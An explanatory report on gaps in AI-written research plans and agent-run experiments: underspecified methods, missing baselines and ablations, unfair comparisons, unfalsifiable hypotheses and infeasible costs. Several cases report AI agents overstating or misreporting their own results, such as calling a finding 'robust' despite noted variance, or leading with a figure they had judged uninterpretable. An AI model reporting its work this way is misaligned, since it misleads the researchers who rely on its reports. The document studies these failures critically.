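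### A missing step in graph attention

One of the descriptions that GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly accepted concerns a graph attention network, a model for linked items such as papers that cite one another. The network updates its representation of each item by taking a weighted average over the items linked to it, its neighbours. The attention mechanism sets the weights. According to the description, it first computes a score for each neighbour *j* of an item *i*:

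*e*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵀ[*Wh*ᵢ ‖ *Wh*ⱼ]

Here *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are lists of numbers that represent the two items, *W* and *a* contain numbers learned in training, and ‖ joins two lists end to end. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

The intended method also applies LeakyReLU before softmax. This function leaves positive scores unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. GPT-5.6 Sol did not flag the missing step and judged the computation sufficiently specified.

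This seemingly minor step changes what the weights depend on. Without it, each score is the sum of two numbers, one that depends only on the item and one that depends only on the neighbour. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the item's number cancels out because it is the same for all its neighbours.

Two items with the same neighbours can weight them differently only if the method applies LeakyReLU to the scores. Suppose two neighbours contribute 1 and −1. Item A contributes 2, so its scores are 3 and 1. Item B contributes −2, so its scores are −1 and −3. Without LeakyReLU, both items give the neighbours weights of 88% and 12%, because the scores differ by 2 in both cases. With LeakyReLU, A's scores and weights stay the same, but B's scores become −0.2 and −0.6, and its weights become 60% and 40%.

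The two-implementers test describes this situation. A programmer who recognises the method and uses a standard library would probably get LeakyReLU automatically. One who codes the equation as written would leave it out, and both programs would run.

### Supplying the missing detail

Ma and colleagues also measured how much difference the missing detail makes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 50 of the real descriptions and asked it to turn each into a specification that someone could implement. Two annotators, who did not know what information the model had received, judged 14% of the specifications ready to implement. When the model was also given the missing detail and told how to resolve it, that rose to 98%.

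The 98% is an upper limit, since the model was given the missing detail and only had to add it. The 14% is more informative because the model had no help. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the missing detail in 7 of the 50 cases and introduced an unsupported assumption in 3. In at least 40 cases it did neither, and mostly wrote a new specification that still lacked the detail. Asking a model to expand a vague plan therefore does not reliably complete it.

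A program has to do something at every step, even where the text it is based on leaves a choice open. In a smaller study, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code from specifications for 20 of the synthetic cases. Ma and colleagues had already prepared tests for each case, using the finished paper and its code.

| Outcome | Without the missing detail | With the missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | 70% | 95% |
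| It passes all the tests | 45% | 85% |
| It implements the intended detail | 30% | 90% |

Without the detail, 14 of the 20 programs ran, but only 6 did what the author intended. Nine passed all the tests, so at least three passed without doing so. Adding the detail raised the number of faithful programs from 6 to 18, an increase too large to dismiss as luck, even though the sample is small and each program covered one component rather than a whole experiment.

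### Why working code can implement the wrong method

A computer stops a program when it cannot carry out an instruction, for example because a file is missing or two lists have incompatible lengths, but it cannot check whether the code does what the author meant. In the geography experiment, the code runs without errors whether it shows the model its first answer during checking or hides it. Both versions produce an accuracy figure, and the researcher would report either one as the result for the proposed method. If the code implements the wrong version, the researcher may abandon an untested idea because the figure is poor, or credit the idea with a good figure that a different method produced.

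When a method leaves out a detail, coding models tend to fill it in with a common default, which makes the substitution hard to see. *ReproAgent* (2026), which concerns systems that turn papers into code, describes "runnable but unfaithful code" as a recurring failure. Such code can pass quick tests and produce plausible results even though it replaces the paper's algorithm with a generic training loop. These systems also drop details that the paper does contain, so vagueness is not the only cause.

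In 2024, Si and colleagues built an agent to write code for 60 of their AI-generated ideas. Thirty-five of the programs ran, and 27 also passed an automatic check that every component of the proposed method was present. But when the researchers read the code, they found the agent had often skipped or changed steps. One program was supposed to test whether a method could detect malicious instructions inserted into sentences, but it only measured whether the model had correctly labelled the sentences as positive or negative.

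More recent systems have the problem too. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five automated research systems. An LLM compared each paper's method section with its code, and counted a mismatch only if the paper described a fundamentally different algorithm. For the four existing systems, between 20% and 80% of papers matched their code. For ScientistOne, Meng and colleagues' own system, which is built to check its claims against its records, 14 of 15 matched. The audit doesn't show how many mismatches began with a vague plan, because a system could also exaggerate the method when it writes the paper.

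### How often models leave such gaps

IdeaAMBIG measures whether models notice gaps, not how often the models' own ideas contain them, since most of its descriptions come from human papers. Some of the synthetic cases come from projects that began as LLM ideas, but they use the finished paper and code rather than the original proposal, and Ma and colleagues added the gaps themselves.

Gaps in a model's own proposal could be easier or harder to deal with than gaps in a published paper. A published paper has usually been revised several times, so its remaining gaps tend to be small. "Linguistic Pivot Constellation" lacks whole procedures, and GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding gaps of that size. But a raw proposal can have many gaps at once, and finding one would not make it ready.

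*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares research ideas from nine models with those in 11,683 published papers. The models proposed their ideas from the titles and abstracts of earlier work that probably inspired each paper. GPT-5.4-mini rated every idea from 0 to 3 on how precisely it identified a mechanism or limiting factor. The human ideas averaged 2.56, compared with 2.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.34 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.76 for Qwen3-8B.

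By this measure, the best model was about as specific as the human researchers, while the small one was clearly vaguer. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because Chen and colleagues extracted their ideas from finished papers, written after the researchers knew what had worked. The rating is also a weak measure of missing steps. The models only had to outline a high-level approach, and an idea can identify a precise problem without explaining how to carry out the solution. "Linguistic Pivot Constellation" identifies the shortage of text in some languages as the obstacle, but two people could still build its similarity matrix differently.

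## Missing baselines and experiments that do not test the idea

A plan can specify every step of its method and still produce a result that nobody can interpret, usually because it doesn't include the necessary comparison.

### What a missing baseline hides

Suppose a researcher's method calls a language model five times per question: once to draft an answer, three times to check it and once to revise it. The method scores 74% on 1,000 questions, while the same model scores 68% with a single call per question, so the method seems to add six percentage points.

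However, the method makes five calls and the baseline makes one, and models often do better with more computation, whatever they use it for. A fairer baseline is sample-and-vote, which has the model answer the same question five times and takes the most common answer. If this also scores 74%, extra computation is enough to explain the whole gain, and the researcher has no evidence that checking helps.

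| Sample-and-vote score (invented) | Conclusion about the method that scores 74% |
|---|---|
| 68% | Repetition adds nothing, so the checking probably produced the gain |
| 71% | Repetition alone would give about half of the gain |
| 74% | The method is no better than repeating the question |
| 77% | The method is a worse use of five calls than repeating the question |

A plan with only the one-call baseline would produce the same two figures, 74% and 68%, in all four rows.

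With 1,000 questions, two methods can get equal scores by chance even if one of them is really up to about four points better. But the researcher proposed that checking caused the improvement, and a method with no checking scored just as high.

Chain-of-Verification, the worked example in the Stanford template, has the same gap, because it makes several model calls per question and its only baseline makes one. The human writers and the LLM both worked from this template, which gave them no example of a fairer comparison, where the baseline gets as many calls as the method.

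### Weak and unfair baselines

An experiment can include a baseline that gives the researcher very little information. Several examples come from AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 research runs that Fei and colleagues analysed. Eight AI agents each attempted 100 tasks based on published papers. For each task, the agents received the background and the open question, but not the paper's conclusion.

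In one run, the agent tested whether a small, interpretable model could forecast heating and cooling loads as well as a deep neural network. It reported that the small model's error was 22.4% lower than the network's. But the network had barely learned anything. Its R² was only 0.076, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average and 1 is a perfect forecast. The agent noted that such networks typically exceed 0.6.

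In a review of its own report, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", yet the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure. Retraining the network could have fixed the comparison, as could adding a persistence forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one.

Other baselines are inadequate because they get worse treatment than the proposed method. An agent running on MiniMax-M3 compared forecasts from LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, with those from an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. LightGBM's forecasts were off by 5.95% on average and the LSTM's by 48.79%. The agent reported an 8.2-fold advantage and concluded that deep sequence models were unnecessary.

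The gap arose because the agent's code gave the two models different inputs. The agent gave LightGBM past values of the quantity it was forecasting, from 1, 3, 24 and 168 hours earlier, along with rolling averages. It gave the LSTM baseline only weather readings, the time of day and whether the hour was a working hour. The agent's own analysis then showed that the strongest predictor was the value from one hour earlier, which the LSTM did not have.

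| Average error | With past values | Without past values |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 5.95% | Not reported |
| LSTM | Not reported | 48.79% |

The two missing cells would separate the effect of the model from the effect of its inputs. If LightGBM without past values also had an error near 49%, the inputs would account for the gap. If the LSTM with past values still did much worse than LightGBM, the agent's conclusion would have some support.

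Unequal tuning also makes a comparison unfair. An agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash tried 15 settings for its own controller and kept the best one, without tuning a baseline as thoroughly. It also let its controller react up to three times as strongly as the baseline.

Fei and colleagues found "baseline and ablation deficit" in 47% of the runs, but they use the label broadly. One of their examples shows a poor use of time rather than a missing baseline. An agent was scored on its average across six problems. It did very badly on one, tried it once more, and then spent its remaining effort on a problem where it had already beaten the reference.

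### Missing and badly designed ablations

Comparing a method with a baseline can show that the method helps, but finding out which part helps requires an ablation. *AbGen* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models design ablations on request, using 1,500 ablations collected from 807 natural language processing papers. For each one, the model received a summary of the paper's background, method and main results, and the name of one component. It had up to 300 words to describe an experiment measuring that component's contribution.

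Experts scored the designs from 1 to 5 on three scales. Importance measures whether the experiment would give valuable insight into the component's role. Faithfulness measures whether the design agrees with the paper's main experiment, and soundness measures whether it is clear and consistent enough to replicate. The table shows five of the 18 models, all of which are now dated.

| Source of the design | Importance | Faithfulness | Soundness | Average |
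|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.65 | 4.93 | 4.83 | 4.80 |
| Original papers | 4.70 | 4.90 | 4.70 | 4.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4.23 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 4.11 |
| o4-mini | 4.23 | 3.78 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4.26 | 3.43 | 4.00 | 3.90 |
| GPT-4o | 3.88 | 3.67 | 3.91 | 3.82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.27 | 3.08 | 3.49 | 3.28 |

DeepSeek-R1-0528 had the highest average of the 18. The human scores are less certain than the models' because they come from two experts who each worked on the same 20 tasks, while each model's scores come from 100 tasks.

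The stronger models fell furthest below the human experts on faithfulness. Qwen3-235B-A22B had the highest importance score of all 18 models but scored 1.5 points below the experts on faithfulness. It usually proposed something worth testing, but its designs often conflicted with the experiment they belonged to. For example, an ablation for the geography method would be flawed in this way if it removed the checking questions and also switched to another dataset, because either change could affect accuracy.

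Zhao and colleagues also examined 100 designs with average scores below 3. Some removed only part of the component they were testing or left out one of the groups needed for the comparison. Others tested a component that hardly mattered or had steps too ambiguous to follow.

Feedback seemed to help a great deal. Experts wrote up to 50 words of criticism on each of 20 poor designs from GPT-4o, which then revised the designs. Average faithfulness rose from 2.1 to 4.2 and soundness from 2.0 to 4.6. But the study had no control in which GPT-4o tried again without feedback. Zhao and colleagues had picked these designs for their low scores, so a second attempt would probably have scored somewhat higher even without feedback.

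GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, mostly failed to distinguish between the models. It gave each of the 18 models an average overall quality score of at least 4.65, including Llama-3.3-70B, which human experts ranked last. Its scores for individual designs correlated only weakly with the experts' scores (0.19). Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest correlation of the 14 judges, at 0.31.

*AbGen*'s task names the component to remove, so it cannot show how often models leave ablations out of their own plans. Noticing that an ablation is missing is a separate skill. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025) presents a benchmark for it, LimitGen, which includes missing ablations that leave a component's contribution unclear as one type of limitation. By LimitGen's standards, a criticism of insufficient experiments should also suggest specific experiments to add.

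### Missing controls

The gain in the invented example could have come from the number of calls, and a gain reported in a real run by an agent on DeepSeek-V4-Pro could have come from the detector's size. The agent compared an ordinary object detector with one that had a wavelet component, which separates coarse detail from fine detail. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary detector scored 0.015 and the wavelet detector 0.150, which the agent reported as a 9.8-fold improvement.

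The wavelet detector also had 1.5 times as many parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A control would be an ordinary detector enlarged to the same size. The ratio was also misleading, because a usable detector scores well above 0.5 and neither detector came close.

Sometimes a control can have only one result. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 simulated how strongly a chemical system favours one of two mirror-image forms. It found a preference of about 2.0 kcal/mol, compared with exactly 0 in the control. But the control used identical sets of molecular arrangements for the two forms, so the difference had to be 0, and the control could not rule out other explanations for the preference.

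The agent had also found that individual energy estimates varied by about 9 kcal/mol, and that one random seed favoured the opposite form. It mentioned both problems in its own review but still called the preference "robust" in its conclusion. The automatic grader gave the run full marks.

### Robustness checks in economics

A robustness check repeats an analysis with other reasonable choices, or tests an assumption behind it, to see whether the conclusion holds. Economists depend on such checks because they often cannot run experiments. A common method in economics is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group.

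Suppose, again with invented numbers, that city A introduces a job-training scheme and its employment rate rises from 60% to 65% in a year. In city B, which has no scheme, the rate rises from 60% to 62%. The estimated effect of the scheme is the difference between the two changes:

(65 − 60) − (62 − 60) = 3 percentage points

This is correct only if employment in city A would also have risen by two points without the scheme. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but a researcher can compare the cities in earlier years. If employment in city A was already rising three points a year faster than in city B, the scheme may have had no effect.

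For *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？*, a September article in the Chinese newspaper *Guangming Daily*, Cui (2026) interviewed an unnamed economics researcher who had looked through nearly all of the more than 200 AI-written papers that a University of Zurich team had made public. The researcher said the papers often omitted parallel-trends tests, sensitivity analyses (which vary the assumptions) and analyses of whether a policy affects some groups more than others, or included them only as a formality. This is one expert's impression, with no counts.

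The article also reports a more favourable result for another system, a set of AI agents that propose research questions from a local database, built by Zhu Chen, an economist at China Agricultural University. In 14 runs the agents produced 79 questions, and 87% met three basic conditions: the variables existed, the research design suited the structure of the data, and the statistical method was feasible. Zhu said the questions passed "in form".

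The two assessments are compatible because Zhu checked questions before anyone had analysed the data, while the other researcher read finished papers. None of Zhu's three conditions concerns robustness checks, so a question could meet all of them and still lead to a paper with no test of parallel trends.

### How research plans score on experimental design

Huang and colleagues provide some evidence of how well models plan experiments in general, which individual runs can't show. Their rubrics score each section of a plan separately. They had eight models write plans for 200 ideas from papers at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. They later tested GPT-5.5 on 100 ideas from ICML 2026, both alone and inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a paper-search tool.

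The table shows the percentage of rubric questions that the plans satisfied, according to an LLM judge. The 2025 scores are for the simplest prompt.

| Model | Ideas from | Methods | Experimental design | Prior work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 2025 | 20.2 | 10.9 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 34.2 | 28.9 | 22.4 |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 50.2 | 39.1 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 81.5 | 67.3 | 17.5 |
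| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 2026 | 91.8 | 80.5 | 40.5 |

Every model, including the four 2025 models that the table leaves out, scored lower on experimental design (planning how to test an idea) than on methods (describing what to build). The gap was about 14 points for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The 2025 and 2026 scores are not directly comparable because the ideas and rubrics differ.

A missed question does not always mean the plan lacks a necessary experiment. GPT-5 lost a mark on the jailbreak idea because its plan did not examine whether jailbreaks do more damage on harder tasks. That analysis would be useful, but the plan could answer the main question without it. Huang and colleagues don't report a separate score for baselines, so the table doesn't show how often plans lacked a baseline.

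Missing baselines may also partly explain the low scores for prior work. To build the rubrics, Huang and colleagues first had a model extract a plan from each paper and told it to prioritize earlier work that the paper compared its method with. A model without information about a competing method cannot propose it as a baseline. With Codex, GPT-5.5 scored 23 points higher on prior work and 13 higher on experimental design. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching papers, because Codex also changed how the model worked.

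### Unsuitable data and metrics

A plan can include an experiment that does not test the idea. One AI-written plan proposed using StereoSet for question answering, but the dataset has no correct answers for scoring a model's output on that task.

Other datasets are the right kind but too small. An agent running on GLM-5.2 studied how much rating agencies agree about companies' environmental and social performance. It collected 17 ratings of five companies, and some pairs of agencies had only two companies in common. For some of these pairs, it reported correlations of 1 or −1. A correlation from two companies always has one of these values, unless an agency gives both companies the same rating, because any two points lie on a straight line. These correlations therefore gave almost no information about how much the agencies agree.

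It is harder to judge whether a metric reflects a study's aim. In an example from Fei and colleagues, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 studied the use of digital technology in small and medium-sized British firms and reported a gap of 24 percentage points between firms of different sizes. The paper on which the task was based had used root-mean-square error, which measures how far predictions are from the true values. The agent made no predictions, so Fei and colleagues classified its metric as misaligned and noted that the run could not answer the intended question.

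The agent had not been shown the paper's result, and its instructions left the choice of method open, so a description of which firms use the technology could be a reasonable response to an open question about adoption. Fei and colleagues found misaligned metrics in 68% of runs, though some of these may be legitimate differences in approach.

### Experiments that cannot settle the hypothesis

In another run, an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash compared several indices as predictors of coronary artery disease. The task called for a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an event occurs in two groups, but the agent simulated patients and recorded only whether each one developed the disease, not when.

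An invented example shows why the timing matters. Suppose 30 of 100 patients in each of two groups develop the disease within ten years. In one group all the cases occur in the first two years, and in the other they all occur in the last two. The yes/no records are identical, so no analysis of them could reveal that patients in the first group became ill much sooner.

The agent's simulation had a second fault, separate from the timing problem. The agent had written the rules linking the indices to the disease, and those rules made an index called METS-IR the best predictor, so the experiment could not test whether it was. Even so, the indices differed by only 0.004 in AUC, a measure of how well a score separates sick patients from healthy ones, and random variation could explain a gap that small.

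### Hypotheses that cannot fail

Fei and colleagues tried to prevent unfalsifiable hypotheses by instructing each agent to name a result that would show its hypothesis was wrong, and to treat the hypothesis as unready if no result could do so.

One agent, running on GLM-5.2, complied without setting a real test. It was studying research that combines AI, AI in networks of connected devices, and urban digital twins (computer models of cities). Its hypothesis was that this combination is an emerging field rather than an established one. The agent would reject the hypothesis only if more than 50% of the papers in its collection covered all three topics and those papers also had a stable, mature core.

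The measured share was about 0.67%, and it would have had to be about 75 times higher to meet the threshold of more than 50%. It was bound to be low, because a paper counted only if it matched four narrow search terms at once. Even a well-established speciality could fall far short of half of a broad collection.

A better test would have set the threshold using a combination of topics that experts already regard as an established field, with its share and growth measured in the same way. If the three-topic combination had reached similar levels, that would have counted against the hypothesis. The agent found growth, from no matching papers in 2019 to 175 in 2025, but its rule for rejecting the hypothesis did not use this.

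An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 had the same task and chose a test that could fail, but used a poor baseline. It found 29 papers that covered all three topics, compared with a baseline of about 51 expected by chance, and concluded that researchers had mostly studied the topics in isolation. That baseline assumes that the topics occur independently of one another across the collection. Fei and colleagues object that research clusters into specialities, so a low count for three narrow terms was nearly guaranteed.

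A simulation's assumptions can easily build in the conclusion it is meant to test. Another agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 compared private buyers with cooperatives in a simulation of 400 farmers. It set payment reliability at 0.72 for private buyers and 0.9 for cooperatives, and contract stability at 0.35 and 0.75. In the results, the two arrangements differed in how well they included farmers. The agent ran the simulation 60 times with different random numbers, which made the estimate more precise but could not show whether real buyers and cooperatives differ in this way. In its review, the agent acknowledged that its assumptions had produced the gap.

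Fitting a model to the answer has a similar effect. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried to explain why four related compounds decompose at different temperatures. It adjusted six parameters until its model matched the four known temperatures to within about 0.1 °C, then presented the match as support for its mechanism. With more adjustable parameters than data points, a close match is weak evidence, because a wrong mechanism might fit just as well. A real test would be to predict the decomposition temperature of a compound left out of the fitting.

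### Whether people make the same omissions

Human researchers also neglect baselines and ablations, as in the human-written "Autoprompting". Zhao and colleagues note that scientists often learn about missing ablations only from peer review. A missing baseline in an AI-written plan is a problem for whoever carries it out, but it isn't evidence that a person would have done better.

To find out whether models omit baselines and ablations more often than people do, someone would have to count the omissions in human and AI proposals on the same topics. Si and colleagues collected suitable proposals but published no such counts. Fei and colleagues studied only AI agents. Huang and colleagues took their reference plans from finished papers, which may include baselines added late in the project or after review. *AbGen* compares models with people, and the people did better. But both were told to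 design an ablation, so the comparison doesn't show which would omit one more often without that instruction.

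## Unrealistic assumptions and infeasible plans

A plan can include every comparison it needs and still fail because its method cannot work or because nobody can afford to run it. Reviewers tend to call all such plans "infeasible", a word with several meanings. Si and colleagues call an idea feasible if a typical PhD student could carry it out in one or two months. *Experiments or Outcomes?* (2026) calls a scientific claim feasible if it agrees with established knowledge and some concrete experiment could support or refute it. A two-month student project testing a claim that physics already rules out would be feasible only by Si and colleagues' definition.

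### Tests for three different failures

An infeasible proposal may depend on a false premise, combine parts that cannot work together, or cost too much. The table gives a test for each failure, with an invented example from the geography experiment.

| Failure | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | With unlimited money and perfect code, would the method still need something that is probably untrue? | The model must answer its checking questions correctly, but it knows no more about those than about the original question |
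| Incompatible components | Does each component receive an input that another component really produces? | The method needs the probability of every word, but the company that runs the model provides only the text |
| Excessive cost | Does the whole project, including baselines and ablations, fit the available computing power, data, labour and time? | Geographers must check a million answers by hand |

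More money can fix a plan that costs too much, and an engineer can often replace an incompatible component, but a plan based on a false premise usually calls for a different idea.

*AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 idea-writing tasks in machine learning, splits feasibility in a similar way. An LLM judge gives each proposal four feasibility scores from 1 to 5. The technical score penalises methods that need information they cannot have, such as the label they are supposed to predict. The data score covers access, licences and labels, and the budget score compares the full set of experiments with a stated limit. The verification score covers whether the metrics and sample size can isolate the claimed effect. None of the four is mainly about whether the idea's premise is true, so a proposal with a false premise could score well on all of them if its test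 is well designed and within budget.

### False premises

Reviewers in the 2024 study objected to several premises of the AI-written ideas. One reviewer called it "quite tricky" to assume that a model can mostly flag its own hallucinations. Another idea assumed that hallucinations are unrelated to the training data, which its reviewer said is generally not considered true. A third idea would work only on tasks with exactly two extremes.

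An idea can also be based on too low an estimate of what models can do. One reviewer was "pretty sure" that current models could simply recite code for inserting data into a binary search tree, a standard exercise for programming students. Si and colleagues classified this comment under weak motivation, but the idea under review also falsely assumed that models had the problem it was meant to solve.

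As models improve, it becomes more realistic to assume that a model can catch its own errors, and less realistic to assume that it fails at basic code. Better models don't help the method that needs exactly two extremes, because the number of extremes depends on the task.

Evidence is mixed on whether models can flag their own errors. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) tested six open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions in English. It trained the models to decline questions, guided only by the probabilities each model had given to the words of its own answers. This worked about as well as training on answers labelled right or wrong. A model's confidence therefore helps predict its mistakes, at least on questions of this type.

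*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which five models overestimated by 20–60% the probability that their answers to reasoning problems were correct. In another study it covers, every model tested was overconfident about which tasks it would complete.

Asking the same question several times does not solve the problem either. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that consistent errors can escape the many detection methods that treat disagreement among a model's answers as a warning sign. If a model wrongly answers five times out of five that Alec Guinness was born in 1916, there is no disagreement to detect.

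The 2024 premise is therefore more realistic now if it means that a model can flag some of its errors, but these results don't support the claim that it can do so reliably. The leading models of late 2026 are far larger than these 8-billion-parameter models and may be better at flagging their own errors.

How reliable the flags must be depends on how the method uses them. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them false, and flags 16 of the false answers and 8 of the true ones. These flags are good enough for a method that withholds every flagged answer, because only 4 of the remaining 76 answers are false and the error rate falls from 20% to about 5%. The same flags could do harm in a method that rewrites every flagged answer, which puts 8 correct answers at risk, or in one that treats every unflagged answer as established fact, which would build on 4 false answers.

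Some ideas rest on premises that would be false even with a perfect model. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which a team of LLM agents, mainly using DeepSeek-V3, generates ideas in natural language processing and refines them over three rounds. Chen and Zhang also examined a few of the system's weaker ideas by hand. These examples illustrate how such ideas fail, but not how often.

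One of these ideas, "ChronoAdapter", trains a small add-on to a language model on questions whose answers change over time, using data from 2015 to 2023. According to the proposal, the model will then make "reasonable predictions" about 2024 if the researcher enters the later date. But a date contains no information about who will resign or which company will fail. Chen and Zhang note that the proposal does not specify what kind of future knowledge is supposed to be predictable.

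A researcher could test the premise on past data by training the add-on only on facts up to 2021 and asking it about 2022. The baseline should repeat the 2021 answers, since most office-holders keep their jobs from one year to the next. If the add-on did not beat that baseline, the test would give no evidence that it had learned to predict the future.

### Components that cannot work together

Another idea from Chen and Zhang's system, "CASPAC-SD", is meant to let one language model switch between tasks such as writing code, answering medical questions and summarising news. The base model is LLaMA-2-7B, which stays unchanged. The method adds 20 learned lists of numbers, *v*₁ to *v*₂₀, and a small network called a router. The router reads a representation of the input text and produces 20 weights, *w*₁ to *w*₂₀, that add up to 1. The weighted sum

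*m* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*₂₀*v*₂₀

then determines how the method adjusts LLaMA for that text. A medical question should produce different weights from a request for code.

The proposal's router takes as input the classification token (CLS) "from the base model's encoder". In an encoder such as BERT, an older type of language model, every position in a text can draw on every other. BERT's developers placed the classification token at the start of each text so that its representation could summarise everything after it.

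LLaMA-2 is a decoder-only model, with no encoder and no such token. It processes text from left to right, so each position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. This suits next-word prediction, but a token at the start of a text cannot summarise the rest.

A programmer might try to follow the proposal anyway by using LLaMA's representation of the first position. That position always holds the same start marker, and nothing comes before it, so its representation is identical for every text. The router would then produce the same weights every time, and *m* would never change. If the router also received the proposal's optional task description, the weights could differ between tasks, but not between two texts on the same task. The code would run without errors, so the researcher might conclude that switching doesn't help when no switching had taken place.

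Chen and Zhang consider this more serious than a missing detail because the central control component depends on a token that the chosen model does not provide. That classification is right, since the token is a faulty inclusion that has to be replaced. But the repair is fairly easy. The router could use the last position, which can draw on the whole text, or an average over all positions, or a separate encoder. Any of these might work, but each is a slightly different method, so the author would still have to choose.

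Another proposal that Chen and Zhang print contains the same mistake. It takes a classification token from LLaMA-3-8B, which is also a decoder. Chen and Zhang don't mention the mistake in their discussion. Both proposals read smoothly because routers and classification tokens often appear together in papers about encoders. To find the mistake, a reader has to check what the named model produces.

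### When a proposal has too many components

A proposal can be unworkable as a whole even when its components are compatible in pairs. The system's "Phoenix-MoTE" idea would monitor industrial machines, such as pumps and gears, for signs of failure. It combines a router that depends on a machine's age and load, a pool of compact "expert" modules, built-in physical models of processes such as wear, a memory of past examples, continual learning across several tasks, and an analysis of how the model reaches its decisions. It must also run on small devices near the machines.

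Chen and Zhang say that the idea is "not obviously impossible" but bundles several hard problems before anyone has shown that one mechanism works. To use an invented figure, if each of the seven parts independently had an 80% chance of working as intended, all seven would work only 21% of the time (0.8⁷). If the system failed, the researcher would not know which part was responsible. Removing the parts one at a time would take seven ablations, and testing every combination would take 128 experiments.

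Parts of the proposal also conflict with one another. Small devices have little memory, but each would have to store the pool of experts and the remembered examples. Catastrophic faults are rare, according to the proposal, so some of the experts meant to specialise in particular faults might have very few examples to learn from.

Repeated refinement can produce this sort of growth. In another case, the system started with a modest idea in which several agents state their confidence and then vote, with votes weighted by confidence. A researcher could test this using only text. After three rounds of refinement, the idea had become "Causal Neuro-Symbolic Swarm Intelligence", a plan for drones to search for earthquake survivors, with validation in a real disaster.

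Chen and Zhang traced where the plan's technical concepts came from. Most of the growth happened in the first round, which ended with 51 concepts, 45 of them not in the initial idea. By the third round there were 60, 47 of them from the round before, so the system was mostly keeping what it had already added.

The drone plan was one of three high-performing proposals selected for this analysis. The system ranks ideas by having an LLM guess which of two summaries a top AI conference accepted, so the ranking does little to favor projects that a small team could finish.

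### The cost of fine-tuning BLOOM

One AI-written plan proposed fine-tuning BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, which means training it further on new data. The plan's reviewer expected delays because of the number of GPUs it would need. GPUs are the processors researchers use to train models, and a large one has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory.

In a common training setup, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes. The parameter itself needs 2 bytes and its gradient, which indicates how to change it, needs another 2. The training software also keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages of past gradients, at 4 bytes each. For the whole model, that comes to

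176 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 2.8 terabytes

Dividing by 80 GB gives 35.2, so the researcher needs at least 36 GPUs. The real number would be higher because training also stores activations, the intermediate results for each batch of text. Few students have access to that much hardware for one project.

LoRA, a widely used technique, reduces the memory needed by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of additional ones, called adapters. The unchanged parameters need no gradients or running averages, so they take up only 2 bytes each, or half a byte if the researcher rounds them to 4 bits. The table assumes that the adapters have 0.1% as many parameters as BLOOM, so they add about 3 GB. It again leaves out activations.

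| Plan | Memory | Minimum number of 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Train all of BLOOM | 2,816 GB | 36 |
| Train adapters, with BLOOM at 16 bits | 355 GB | 5 |
| Train adapters, with BLOOM at 4 bits | 91 GB | 2 |
| Train all of a smaller, 7-billion-parameter BLOOM | 112 GB | 2 |

The reviewer's objection is therefore correct for full fine-tuning but much weaker if adapters are enough for the research question. They probably are if the researcher only wants a model that follows a new prompt format. But adapters can't test what happens when training changes every parameter, so the smaller BLOOM would be a better substitute for studying that.

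A plan that fits in memory may still take too much time. The main budget in *AlphaIdeaBench* is four 40 GB A100 GPUs, 200 GPU-hours, $200 for paid access to models, eight weeks, and 40 hours of human annotation. The 4-bit plan fits in the GPUs' combined 160 GB of memory. Training on 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) would take very roughly 20 to 30 GPU-hours if the software used the GPUs efficiently. Five runs, to cover ablations and different random seeds, would use 100 to 150 of the 200 hours. The benchmark's smaller "student" budget has one A100 and 20 GPU-hours, which even the 4-bit plan would exceed.

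Labour is harder to reduce. Reviewers in the 2024 study also worried about plans that required new datasets or evaluation by native speakers and cultural experts. One plan from Chen and Zhang's system calls for collecting text, speech and images from people and machines, annotating them for cognitive biases, and then testing a detector live in social media moderation and customer service. The model that wrote the plan rated its feasibility 7 out of 10 and estimated that data collection and model development could be done within one to two months. If the dataset had 10,000 items and two people spent a minute on each, annotation alone would take 333 hours, about eight times the 40 hours in *AlphaIdeaBench*.

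### Whether models can plan within a budget

When Zhou and colleagues gave models an explicit budget, the stronger models' proposals mostly seemed to stay within it. Eight idea-generation systems running on the same strong model scored close to the maximum on feasibility. Weaker models scored lower, and Llama 4 Scout scored low on budget feasibility in particular.

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. The models' ideas were consistently weaker on feasibility than on other qualities, and the best model on feasibility was o3, which is now dated. Proposals typically named data without a plan for getting it, or described training without listing the resources needed.

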